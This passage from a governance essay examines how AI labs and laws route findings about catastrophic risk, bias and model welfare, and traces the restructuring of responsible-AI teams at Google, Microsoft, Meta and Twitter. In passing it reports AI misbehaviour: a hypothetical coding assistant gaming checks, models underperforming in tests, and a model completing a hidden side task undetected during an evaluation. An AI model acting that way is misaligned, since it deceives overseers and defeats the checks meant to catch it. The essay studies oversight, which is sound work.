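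This arrangement assigns findings according to the model they concern, regardless of the kind of harm. It works well for dangers that appear only at a certain level of ability, but much less well for behaviour that is a nuisance today and a warning about later models. When the hypothetical coding assistant writes code that passes the checks without doing the job, that is a defect Safety Systems should fix. It is also a small example of the problem Superalignment existed to solve, because people will find such cheating harder to spot as models improve. The dialect effect would presumably go to Safety Systems too, since it concerns a current model, but OpenAI did not list bias among that team's tasks.

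OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave one team, Preparedness, the job of gathering proposals from Safety Systems, Superalignment and other teams and reporting regularly to a new Safety Advisory Group. But this job covered only catastrophic risks, and OpenAI listed its work on bias separately. OpenAI has since dissolved Superalignment. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded Preparedness in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this.

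Google DeepMind divides the work more by severity. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and products against Google's AI Principles, which include avoiding unfair bias. A separate AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people. So there is, at least on paper, a senior body to review fairness findings.

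One of Microsoft's reviews depends on how a customer or product team plans to use a system. Under the company's Responsible AI Standard, staff must report a planned use to its Office of Responsible AI if that use could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A hiring tool would clearly qualify, but a general coding assistant might not, even if it serves some groups badly, because nobody plans to use it for anything sensitive.

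Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is a separate document for the company's most powerful models and uses different categories. It sets capability thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI also shared a Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve either company's release of any model above a certain capability level, starting with GPT-4. The board considered only releases, so it had no say over whether to train a model.

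### Which dangers have thresholds

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company limits itself to risks of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It makes a capability a "Tracked Category" only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
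2. OpenAI can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe by its definition.
4. People could not already cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with tools such as those available in 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Three capabilities currently qualify: biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

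Discrimination would have difficulty meeting at least two of these criteria. It existed long before 2021, although AI arguably makes it possible on a new scale. The harm also usually comes from many separate decisions, and some of it can be remedied. Possible harm to a model is excluded more simply, because OpenAI's definition counts only injured people and lost money.

Requiring a measurable capability makes sense for setting a threshold, but it makes unexpected findings harder to include, because a behaviour that nobody has explained usually has no test. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to search continually for "unknown unknowns", its term for kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had listed yet. The 2025 version has no process of that name, but it provides for periodic reviews and adds a list of Research Categories for dangers that OpenAI can't yet measure well, such as a model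 deliberately underperforming in tests. OpenAI could add an anomaly to that list, but only after someone had thought of a way for it to contribute to severe harm.

Before a release, staff send the test results to the Safety Advisory Group, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The group recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. In Abbott's terms, even the body in charge of OpenAI's most serious risks is an adviser. A threshold guarantees that a finding reaches the people who decide, but it doesn't give the team that made the finding a veto.

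In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman thought the 2025 version was clearer than the previous one about how tests and safeguards fit together. But he objected that OpenAI generally did not say how confident it had to be in the safeguards, so it had not committed to much.

OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for models in training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an automated monitor that checks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams together. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Alerting several teams at once and pausing when in doubt removes two of the ways a finding can get lost, but only for the listed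 behaviours. A model that berated itself or performed worse in dialect would not trigger such an alert unless it also showed one of those behaviours.

OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks that summer, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating in September. The pause was an expensive response to a danger with a clear owner and a written threshold, so it counts somewhat against the view that executives overrule findings that are expensive to act on. The evidence is weaker because the security incident happened at the same time.

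### Persuasion and the promise to pause

Until April 2025, OpenAI also had thresholds for persuasion. It rated a model High if the model's content was about as persuasive as someone able to change opinion across a whole country, and it would not release a model that still rated High after safeguards. OpenAI then removed the category, saying that persuasion did not meet its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It now relies on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the clearer risk categories in the revised framework, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, voiced concerns about the framework as a whole.

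On paper, the removal shifted responsibility for persuasion from people who test models before release towards people who monitor what users do afterwards. That makes sense for propaganda campaigns, which have a user behind them, but it could miss a chatbot that tends to make lonely users dependent on it. Investigators looking for influence operations would find nothing, because no bad actor is involved, and testers would have no threshold to compare the behaviour with. OpenAI studies emotional well-being and bias outside the framework, but doesn't state there what result would hold up a release.

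Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind made the opposite choice and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a capability with its own danger level, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The two companies had access to much the same research on persuasion, so they probably disagreed about what such a framework is for. The previous version of DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, listed its two councils and a Google compliance council among the bodies that might approve the response when a model came close to a danger level.

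European rules then brought manipulation back into OpenAI's frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new laws. The framework lists four systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It sets three levels of danger for each of the first three but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and still prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

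The same document lists who may propose changes to it, including the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. No one on the list has fairness or model welfare in their title. A specialist who thought OpenAI had left out an important kind of harm would first have to convince one of these people.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. It first applied a stricter set of protections in May 2025. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge to pause, which had been central to the policy. According to the Digital Minds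 Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic took significant responsibility for the change and explained the reasoning, while critics thought Anthropic had put competition ahead of principle.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has chapters on a roadmap of safety goals and on Risk Reports, with provision for external review. A separate chapter contains recommendations for the whole industry. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

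A promise to pause gives a lot of power to whoever measures the danger, because the measurement determines whether the company pauses. A Risk Report leaves more of the decision to its readers, but it can include an odd result that falls short of any threshold, and an outside reviewer may ask about it. However, Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, which leaves ordinary bias and model welfare to other documents.

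### What companies must report

California and the European Union both require developers of the most capable models to report certain events, but they define those events very differently. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As the governor signed it in September 2025, the law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

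1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not apply within an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

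The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's summary mentions only deaths alongside the figure of 50 and omits serious injuries.

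Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

Only the fourth kind of incident can occur before anyone gets hurt, so it matters most for early findings. But the exemption for evaluations is wide. Anthropic would not have to report that Mythos 5.1 sometimes completed its hidden side task undetected, because this happened in a test that researchers had built to see whether it could. The company might have to report similar deception in an employee's ordinary coding session, if the behaviour also showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely.

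In the EU, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must report serious incidents, and the voluntary code of practice for such models sets out how. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
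- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the code, a company must make its first report within 2 days of learning that its model was involved in disrupting critical infrastructure. The limit is 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company. It is 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment and for infringements of fundamental rights.

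The laws and OpenAI's framework set different thresholds for harm. Suppose a model acts on its own in a cyberattack on a hospital network and 60 people die. That exceeds California's threshold, and the EU would have required a report after the first death. But OpenAI's definition of severe harm refers to thousands of casualties, so the company would have to report an event far smaller than those its main framework was written to prevent.

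### Where unequal treatment falls

SB 53 doesn't cover discrimination, but the EU definition can, because it refers to fundamental rights, which include protection from discrimination. If an employer's hiring tool ran on a lab's model and unlawfully rejected applicants from one ethnic group, the lab might have to report it. A test that revealed the same tendency before release would not count as an incident. The lab would also have to learn about the rejections from the employer, which would have little reason to disclose them.

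Older laws deal with discrimination more directly. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers employment, the Fair Housing Act covers housing and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending. The EU has directives on equal treatment in employment and on racial equality, and the racial equality directive also covers goods and services. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary.

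Guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978 generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer accepted 50% of one group and 35% of another, the ratio would be 0.7, and the employer would be expected to explain the difference. A fairness team could use this rule in its own tests, but the rule applies to the outcome of a selection process, and a general-purpose model doesn't select anyone until a customer uses it for that purpose.

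These laws mostly place duties on the employer, landlord or lender, though a supplier can also face claims. In 2024, a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to argue in *Mobley v. Workday* that a maker of screening software had acted as the employers' agent. But the hypothetical coding assistant is not used to decide who gets a job, home or loan. A dialect speaker who gets worse code from it would probably have no claim under the three American statutes, and the lab's fairness staff could not tell a manager that the law required a fix.

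Possible harm to a model does not count under any of these laws. SB 53 and the AI Act could at most treat damage to a model as damage to its owner's property.

The table uses OpenAI's documents unless a cell names another company. "None found" means that the frameworks and job advertisements discussed here contain no answer.

| Kind of finding | Written owner | Threshold | Who decides | Duty to report outside |
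|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Preparedness, with the Safety Advisory Group | High and Critical | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse | California and EU, after defined harm |
| Deceiving the developer or undermining safeguards | Safety Advisory Group reviews it as a Research Category | Exploratory levels only | Chief executive or delegate | California, sometimes before any harm; EU, after a serious incident |
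| Political manipulation | Staff who investigate misuse | None since April 2025; Google DeepMind has one | None found | EU, after a serious incident |
| Unequal treatment of groups | None found; at Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI for sensitive uses | None in the frontier frameworks | None found | EU, if it infringes rights law |
| Possible distress in a model | None found; at Anthropic, the model welfare programme | None found | None found | None |

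### Job descriptions and practice

Anthropic's advertisement for a welfare researcher lists four teams that the person will often work with: Interpretability, Finetuning, Alignment Science and Safeguards. Finetuning is important because that team can change how a model behaves. The researcher may also put interventions into the live product, such as letting models end distressing conversations. The role therefore goes beyond advising, but the advertisement mentions only low-cost interventions and gives the researcher no say over a release. It also lists no fairness team, so a welfare researcher who wanted to know whether apparent distress varied with the user's dialect would have to work out whom to ask.

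According to the Digital Minds Newsletter, Anthropic's welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 reported "answer thrashing", in which the model swings back and forth between answers and appears distressed. Interpretability researchers linked it to internal patterns suggestive of panic and frustration. The finding had an owner and appeared in the system card, but welfare staff can't point to any level of apparent panic at which the policy on catastrophic risks requires someone to act.

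A company can also describe a job more broadly in public than its framework does. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* that when OpenAI advertised the role in December 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned users' mental health as well as cybersecurity. Mental health isn't among the framework's Tracked Categories, so whoever took the job might well look into it, but would have to do so without a threshold. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the listing said the new head would lead the framework's execution and sit within Safety Systems, the organisation originally responsible for current models. The division by time horizon had evidently become less strict.

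Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, said about 200 people worked on safety at the company, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a live blog of the two men's court case. The groups he listed included safety systems, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations. None of these had bias or model welfare as its stated subject, but a short courtroom answer can easily leave things out, and people in the alignment or policy groups may work on bias every day.

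Formal documents have the same weakness. OpenAI's framework allows leadership to reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, but it doesn't show how often leadership has done so. If leadership had never rejected the advice, the group could be powerful despite its advisory status, or it might have learned to recommend only what leadership would accept. A list of decisions would not easily distinguish these explanations, so researchers would need to know which recommendations the group considered and then dropped.

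Company frameworks on catastrophic risk now have some legal force. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out their published frameworks. It has no equivalent rule for promises about bias testing or model welfare, although general rules against deceiving consumers may apply. Outsiders therefore have somewhat better reason to believe a company's description of its testing for weapons risks than its description of its fairness work.

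### Ways to raise a concern

OpenAI employees can use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to report possible violations of the Preparedness Framework or problems with how the company implements it. They can also ask for a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, within limits for sensitive information. This could reduce the structural secrecy that Vaughan described, because someone on another team can see the evidence without waiting for a manager to pass it on. In an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised staff a way to notify its Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously of possible noncompliance.

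These channels work best for someone who believes the company has broken a rule. A fairness analyst who finds that a model cheats more often in dialect may have found something important that breaks no rule.

SB 53 similarly limits its whistleblower protections to employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on their reports. A safety researcher clearly qualifies, but a fairness or welfare researcher may not, even if they are the first to notice a catastrophic danger. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, including a fairness analyst who reports illegal discrimination. It may not protect an analyst whose findings are worrying but legal.

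OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan covers a wider range of reports, which can come from employees, automated monitoring, regulators, the press or ordinary support tickets. Staff then decide whether an event qualifies as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. OpenAI's public summary doesn't give the definition of an incident that they use. Depending on how staff classify it, a support ticket about a chatbot that calls itself worthless could reach a safety researcher or go back to the product team as a bug.

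Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, also describes systems that let some Claude instances (running copies of the model) working inside the company raise concerns directly. The concerns can be about the model's own welfare, Anthropic's conduct or anything else, and Anthropic says it will document and investigate them. For now, the company wants Claude to avoid reporting human wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, so a Claude instance relies more on this internal route than an employee would.

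One advantage of this channel over the human ones is that a report does not have to concern a particular policy or kind of harm. An instance that worked on the invented coding assistant's logs could mention the apologies, the shortcuts and the dialect in one message. But staff could reasonably doubt a model's report because, like its answers in welfare interviews, it is a product of training. Someone at Anthropic would still have to decide which team should read it.

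## The record of responsible-AI teams at Google, Microsoft, Meta and Twitter

A written remit works only while someone is there to carry it out. Between 2021 and 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Twitter moved, merged, cut or closed responsible-AI teams about a dozen times. If dissolving a team makes a company less able to notice problems, the effect should be visible in these cases.

The record is biased in predictable ways. Companies announce why they moved people but rarely mention which tests ended. Former staff tell journalists what ended, but they may not know what their colleagues continued after they left. Dates, headcounts and reporting lines are fairly reliable, but claims about the consequences are much less reliable.

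### Google's reviewers and researchers

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. It then set up a Responsible Innovation team to review projects against the principles. The team included user researchers, social scientists, ethicists and human rights specialists, according to 9to5Google, and made the first assessment of each project. Senior experts advised on harder cases, and a council of executives decided the hardest. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, said most projects in the first 100 reviews agreed with the principles, but some reviews had led to changes in research on lip-reading software, WinBuzzer reported.

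Google's research division also had an Ethical AI team, which computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led. Its researchers chose their own questions and published the answers, while Responsible Innovation examined projects that other teams brought to it. This made the Ethical AI team much better placed to find kinds of problems nobody had asked about.

In 2020 they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and others, about the race to build ever larger language models. The paper argued that training such models uses a great deal of energy, that text from the web over-represents some people and repeats their prejudices, and that developers were collecting more text than they could document. It also warned that readers tend to assume someone meant what a fluent text says. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings likely words together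 without reference to meaning.

That November, a Google manager told the paper's Google authors to withdraw it or take their names off it. Gebru set conditions for doing so, including an explanation of who had objected and why, and said she would arrange to leave if Google did not meet them. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says Google fired her.

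Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had gone to internal review a day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks. He also said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied publicly that reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest letter.

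Dean's objection looks like boundary work, because he treated an unwelcome argument as a failure of scholarship. It may still have had some merit, since a paper with a long bibliography can leave out the studies that weaken its case. The inconsistency that Le Roux described is harder to explain away. The division of labour had worked up to the point where the researchers noticed the problem, described it and took ownership of it, but the work then got no further than a dispute about whether they could publish.

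Reuters reported later that month that Google had added a "sensitive topics" review, which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as classifying people by race or gender. A researcher who expects them to object may choose another subject, and outsiders would never learn about the study that was dropped.

### Centralisation under Marian Croak

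In February 2021 Google put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI. Croak, who had been working on site reliability (keeping online services running), would report to Dean. Fortune (2021) quotes her asking, "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" and saying that conflict within the field could be polarising.

The next day Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Samy Bengio, who had overseen the ethics group, resigned in April (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021, *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*).

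Google executives promised staff that new rules for reviewing research would come before July, according to The Star's *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (2021). Google says in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) that it made the review more consistent and transparent, and appointed human resources specialists to look at certain sensitive departures. In May 2021, Croak announced that the ethics research department would double to 200 people. A year later, some former members told Tech Brew that they had seen little progress (*One year after promising to double AI ethics team*, 2022).

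Work on new ways of detecting bias continued, however. Developers had usually sorted skin tones with a six-point scale that a dermatologist designed in 1975 to measure sensitivity to sunlight. It has too few dark tones, so developers who tested a system with it could miss failures that affected some dark-skinned users. In 2022 Google released a ten-tone alternative by the sociologist Ellis Monk and began using it in products such as its phones and image search. In 2023 Google staff from responsible AI, speech recognition and the Assistant product worked with Howard University to collect recordings of African American English, because speech recognition handled it poorly. The invented coding assistant would need a similarly mixed team.

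These projects count against the prediction that a company loses its ability to find new kinds of problem when it breaks up a team. They don't refute it, because by 2022 Google had been asking how to classify skin tones for about two years. They also concern faults in particular products, which engineers can fix. "Stochastic Parrots" had asked whether Google should be building such large models at all, and nobody outside the company can tell whether anyone there still had the job of asking that. Gebru and Mitchell carried on their research elsewhere, but without access to Google's unreleased models.

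### Reviews of Imagen and Bard

In 2022, Google moved its Responsible Innovation team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity and called the move a milestone. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* describes hundreds of reviews that year, most of which ended in approval on the condition that the product team follow the reviewers' suggestions. That could mean that the reviewers had real influence over products or that they rarely asked for anything difficult.

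One review clearly affected a release. Reviewers of Imagen and Parti, two models that turned written descriptions into pictures, foresaw deepfakes, violent and pornographic images, and stereotypes. Google at first stopped the models from drawing people, even for employees, who were disappointed because rival systems had no such limit. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces, showed that an existing classifier could pick out the photorealistic ones, and relaxed the rule to allow people without photorealistic faces. Blocking photorealistic faces reduced the risk of deepfakes but not of stereotypes. In small internal tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match occupations to Western gender roles, and Google decided not to release it to the public without further safeguards.

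OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google hurried to produce a competitor, Bard, which it opened to the public in March 2023. In April, Nico Grant and Karen Weise of the New York Times reported that two of the reviewers had recommended against releasing Bard. Jen Gennai, who had founded and led the team, removed the recommendation and, by their account, played down the risks. Gennai answered that reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks before passing the document to senior leaders.

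The two cases are unusually useful to compare because the same team had the same advisory role in both, and its members raised broadly similar worries about harmful output. Commercial pressure to release changed the most. Google could hold Imagen back with fairly little commercial harm, but by early 2023 investors and journalists were asking where its chatbot was. The comparison is imperfect because the account of Imagen comes from Google itself and Bard launched with restrictions. Even so, it is the strongest evidence from these companies for the commercial explanation, because the division of labour hardly changed between the two decisions.

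Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports that the number of reviews more than doubled in 2023, to over 500. If the core team had about 30 people, that is roughly one review per person every three weeks, although volunteers and product areas with their own reviewers shared the work. The company had by then built a catalogue of common risks and standard remedies, which makes reviews faster and more consistent, but at that pace a reviewer has little time for a behaviour that isn't in it.

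One entry in the catalogue concerned sentience, which is now a model welfare question. A year after an engineer declared its LaMDA model sentient, Google listed "perceived sentience" among the misunderstandings that lifelike output can cause. It restricted how Bard could refer to itself, including any suggestion that it was human. This is a sensible way to protect users from being misled, but it also settles the question of sentience as a matter of product design and makes the model's statements about itself even less useful to anyone who later wants to study them.

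### Google breaks up one team and moves another

Gennai left suddenly in January 2024, and Google broke up Responsible Innovation. BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* reports that about 90% of the roughly 30 staff moved to trust and safety and the rest stayed where they were. Google said the work would continue in a stronger form, but some employees doubted the company could still hold itself to its principles.

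The people and probably many of the tests survived this move. But trust and safety staff mostly ask whether content breaks a policy, whereas Responsible Innovation could ask whether a project was a good idea. In 2022, for example, its members worked with outside human rights experts on how to judge surveillance technology, including who would use it and for what. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to build certain surveillance tools. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone still applies the reviewers' method.

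Google made a second change in April 2024. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in a memo to staff, *Building for our AI future*, that responsible-AI teams in the research division would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". This reversed a separation Google had made the year before, when it merged its main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind but, according to Fortune (2023), put responsible-AI research under a different executive, James Manyika.

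Google had an obvious reason to act, having recently paused Gemini's image generator for putting people of the wrong ethnicity into historical scenes, according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*. Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range makes no sense. A fairness specialist who sees a model during training may catch such a mistake or find a better remedy for bias than the tuning that caused it. After launch, the specialist can usually do little except recommend a filter.

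### The 2026 transfer to global affairs

In late August 2026 Google told staff it was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into global affairs, the division that runs its lobbying and public policy. The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also studies chatbots' psychological effects on users, according to *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report by Erin Woo. So despite its name, the team does some of the work that other labs give to safety researchers.

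Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, but the company refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that staff feared they would be less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Google responded that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products.

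Google's reasoning is almost the reverse of that given in 2024 by Pichai, who argued that the teams had to be near the people who build models. Both arguments have some merit, since testers can learn early what a new model can do by working beside its builders, and can compare findings by working beside each other. But Google has given both reasons within two and a half years for moves in opposite directions, so we can't learn much from either about why it moved the teams.

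The staff who moved from DeepMind to global affairs exchanged one conflict of interest for another. A team inside DeepMind, like NASA's safety staff, depends for funding on the people whose work it checks. Global affairs doesn't have to ship a model by a certain date, but it does have to persuade governments that Google's products are safe, so it could find a study of psychological harm very inconvenient.

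Access may matter more. The transferred team will keep its use of DeepMind's computing resources, while groups working on model behaviour, privacy and security will stay in DeepMind, according to Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an unsigned summary. With those resources, the team could repeat a known test on a finished model without asking anybody. But computing access wouldn't reveal that a new training method had produced something odd in an unfinished model, which people usually learn from colleagues who sit near them.

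Release decisions may also have moved further from the testers. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum in DeepMind that approves model releases. If the forum is still there, the people who test for weapons risks and the people who approve the model now work in different divisions. A score above a danger level should be easier to communicate between divisions than a tester's unease about how a chatbot talks to its users.

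DeepMind was plainly under commercial pressure. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) described trouble at the lab a little over two weeks before the transfer became public, and the lab changed its chief executive the same month. This does not show that Google moved the team to release models faster. Three months is also too short to tell whether the team finds less. Readers can check whether reports on future Gemini models include any kind of problem that earlier reports did not mention.

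### Microsoft: writing the rules and applying them

Microsoft had two responsible-AI groups. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules and reviewed sensitive uses. The Ethics and Society team worked with the people designing products and helped them apply the rules to a particular button, default setting or data set. In March 2023, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had closed Ethics and Society. The team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and Microsoft eliminated their jobs during a round of 10,000 layoffs but kept the Office of Responsible AI.

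A former member of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team told Platformer that product staff would read the principles from the Office of Responsible AI and not know how to apply them. The team showed them how, and wrote rules where none existed. For example, it had designed a card game called Judgment Call, in which players write imaginary reviews of a product from the points of view of different people it affects. The game can help players discover harms that no one has listed.

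In Abbott's terms, the office held the abstract knowledge and the team did much of the inference. For the coding assistant that cheats more often when users write in dialect, the office could require product staff to check that the system works equally well for different groups. Someone would still have to think of dialect speakers as a group, realise that the cheating matters as well as the accuracy, and arrange a test. An experienced product manager might do all three, but one who has never seen such a case could follow every rule and miss the problem.

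Microsoft's reason for the 2022 cut is unusually well documented because Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told staff that the chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused because the pressure had not changed. He also said the team was not disappearing, since its work would move into the product groups. In its public statement, Microsoft emphasised that it had increased the number of people responsible for its AI principles over the previous six years.

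The statement may well be accurate. In May 2023 the company counted nearly 350 people who worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full time, and it later reported more than 400. So the number of staff with some responsibility for this work grew, while the group that specialised in applying the rules no longer existed. That group's warning about the company's image generator is documented, but what happened to its everyday advice to designers is unknown. Some former members took their skill in applying the rules to product groups, but nobody has published whether those groups gave them time to use it.

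### Meta: from specialists to questionnaires

Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. According to the Wall Street Journal, the team had about two dozen engineers, ethicists and others, who consulted outsiders about the possible harms of new products. Meta said most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company, though it did not guarantee them jobs. It also said it preferred teams devoted to specific issues. That preference is understandable, because such teams know their subjects and have ways to measure them. But they are less suited to spotting harms that nobody has yet identified as an issue, which Responsible Innovation was meant to anticipate.

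Meta also had a separate Responsible AI team, set up in 2019. In a 2021 investigation for MIT Technology Review, Karen Hao reported that Facebook's leadership had steered the team towards algorithmic bias and away from misinformation and polarisation, although its members had the skills to study those too. Reducing polarisation might have meant showing users less of what kept them on the site. If Hao is right, commercial pressure influenced what the team studied long before there were any findings to overrule, and the resulting gap would have looked to outsiders like an ordinary division of labour.

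Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, already weakened by layoffs, in November 2023. The Information reported that most of the remaining members would join the group building generative AI products and others would work on AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible development across the company. The change put specialists closer to model building, as Google's move did five months later. It may also have given them more influence, because Business Insider had reported that the old team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before anyone adopted its proposals. But the specialists now worked with people who had a product to finish, and they no longer had a separate team that could judge whether product work was taking up all their time.

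Meta next planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and social risks, according to internal documents that NPR reported on in May 2025. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said that it would automate only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues. Later that year it cut jobs in its risk organisation as it replaced manual reviews with automated ones.

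The system could easily be better than a tired reviewer at handling routine changes, since it covers every question every time. But its answers depend on what the product team reports. A team that hasn't noticed anything strange will describe its product as routine, and the case won't reach the people whose job is to recognise the strange ones. Zvika Krieger, who had been director of Responsible Innovation, told NPR that product managers and engineers are mostly not privacy experts, and that earlier self-assessments had sometimes turned into box-ticking that missed important risks. Krieger was hardly neutral, since Meta closed the team he had run, but the questionnaire's reliance on what product teams report is an independent reason to take his point seriously.

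### Twitter: a published audit and an unfinished question

Twitter's ethics team, led by the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, was short-lived and unusually public. In September 2020, users noticed that the software that cropped oversized pictures for the timeline seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. Twitter said its tests before launch had found no racial or gender bias, and promised to look again.

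Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra published the new analysis in May 2021. They gave the cropping model pairs of faces from different groups and recorded which one it selected. They found an 8% difference from equal treatment in favour of women over men and a 4% difference in favour of white people over Black people. The difference in favour of white faces was 7% among women and 2% among men, so a test by race alone would have hidden the larger disparity for Black women.

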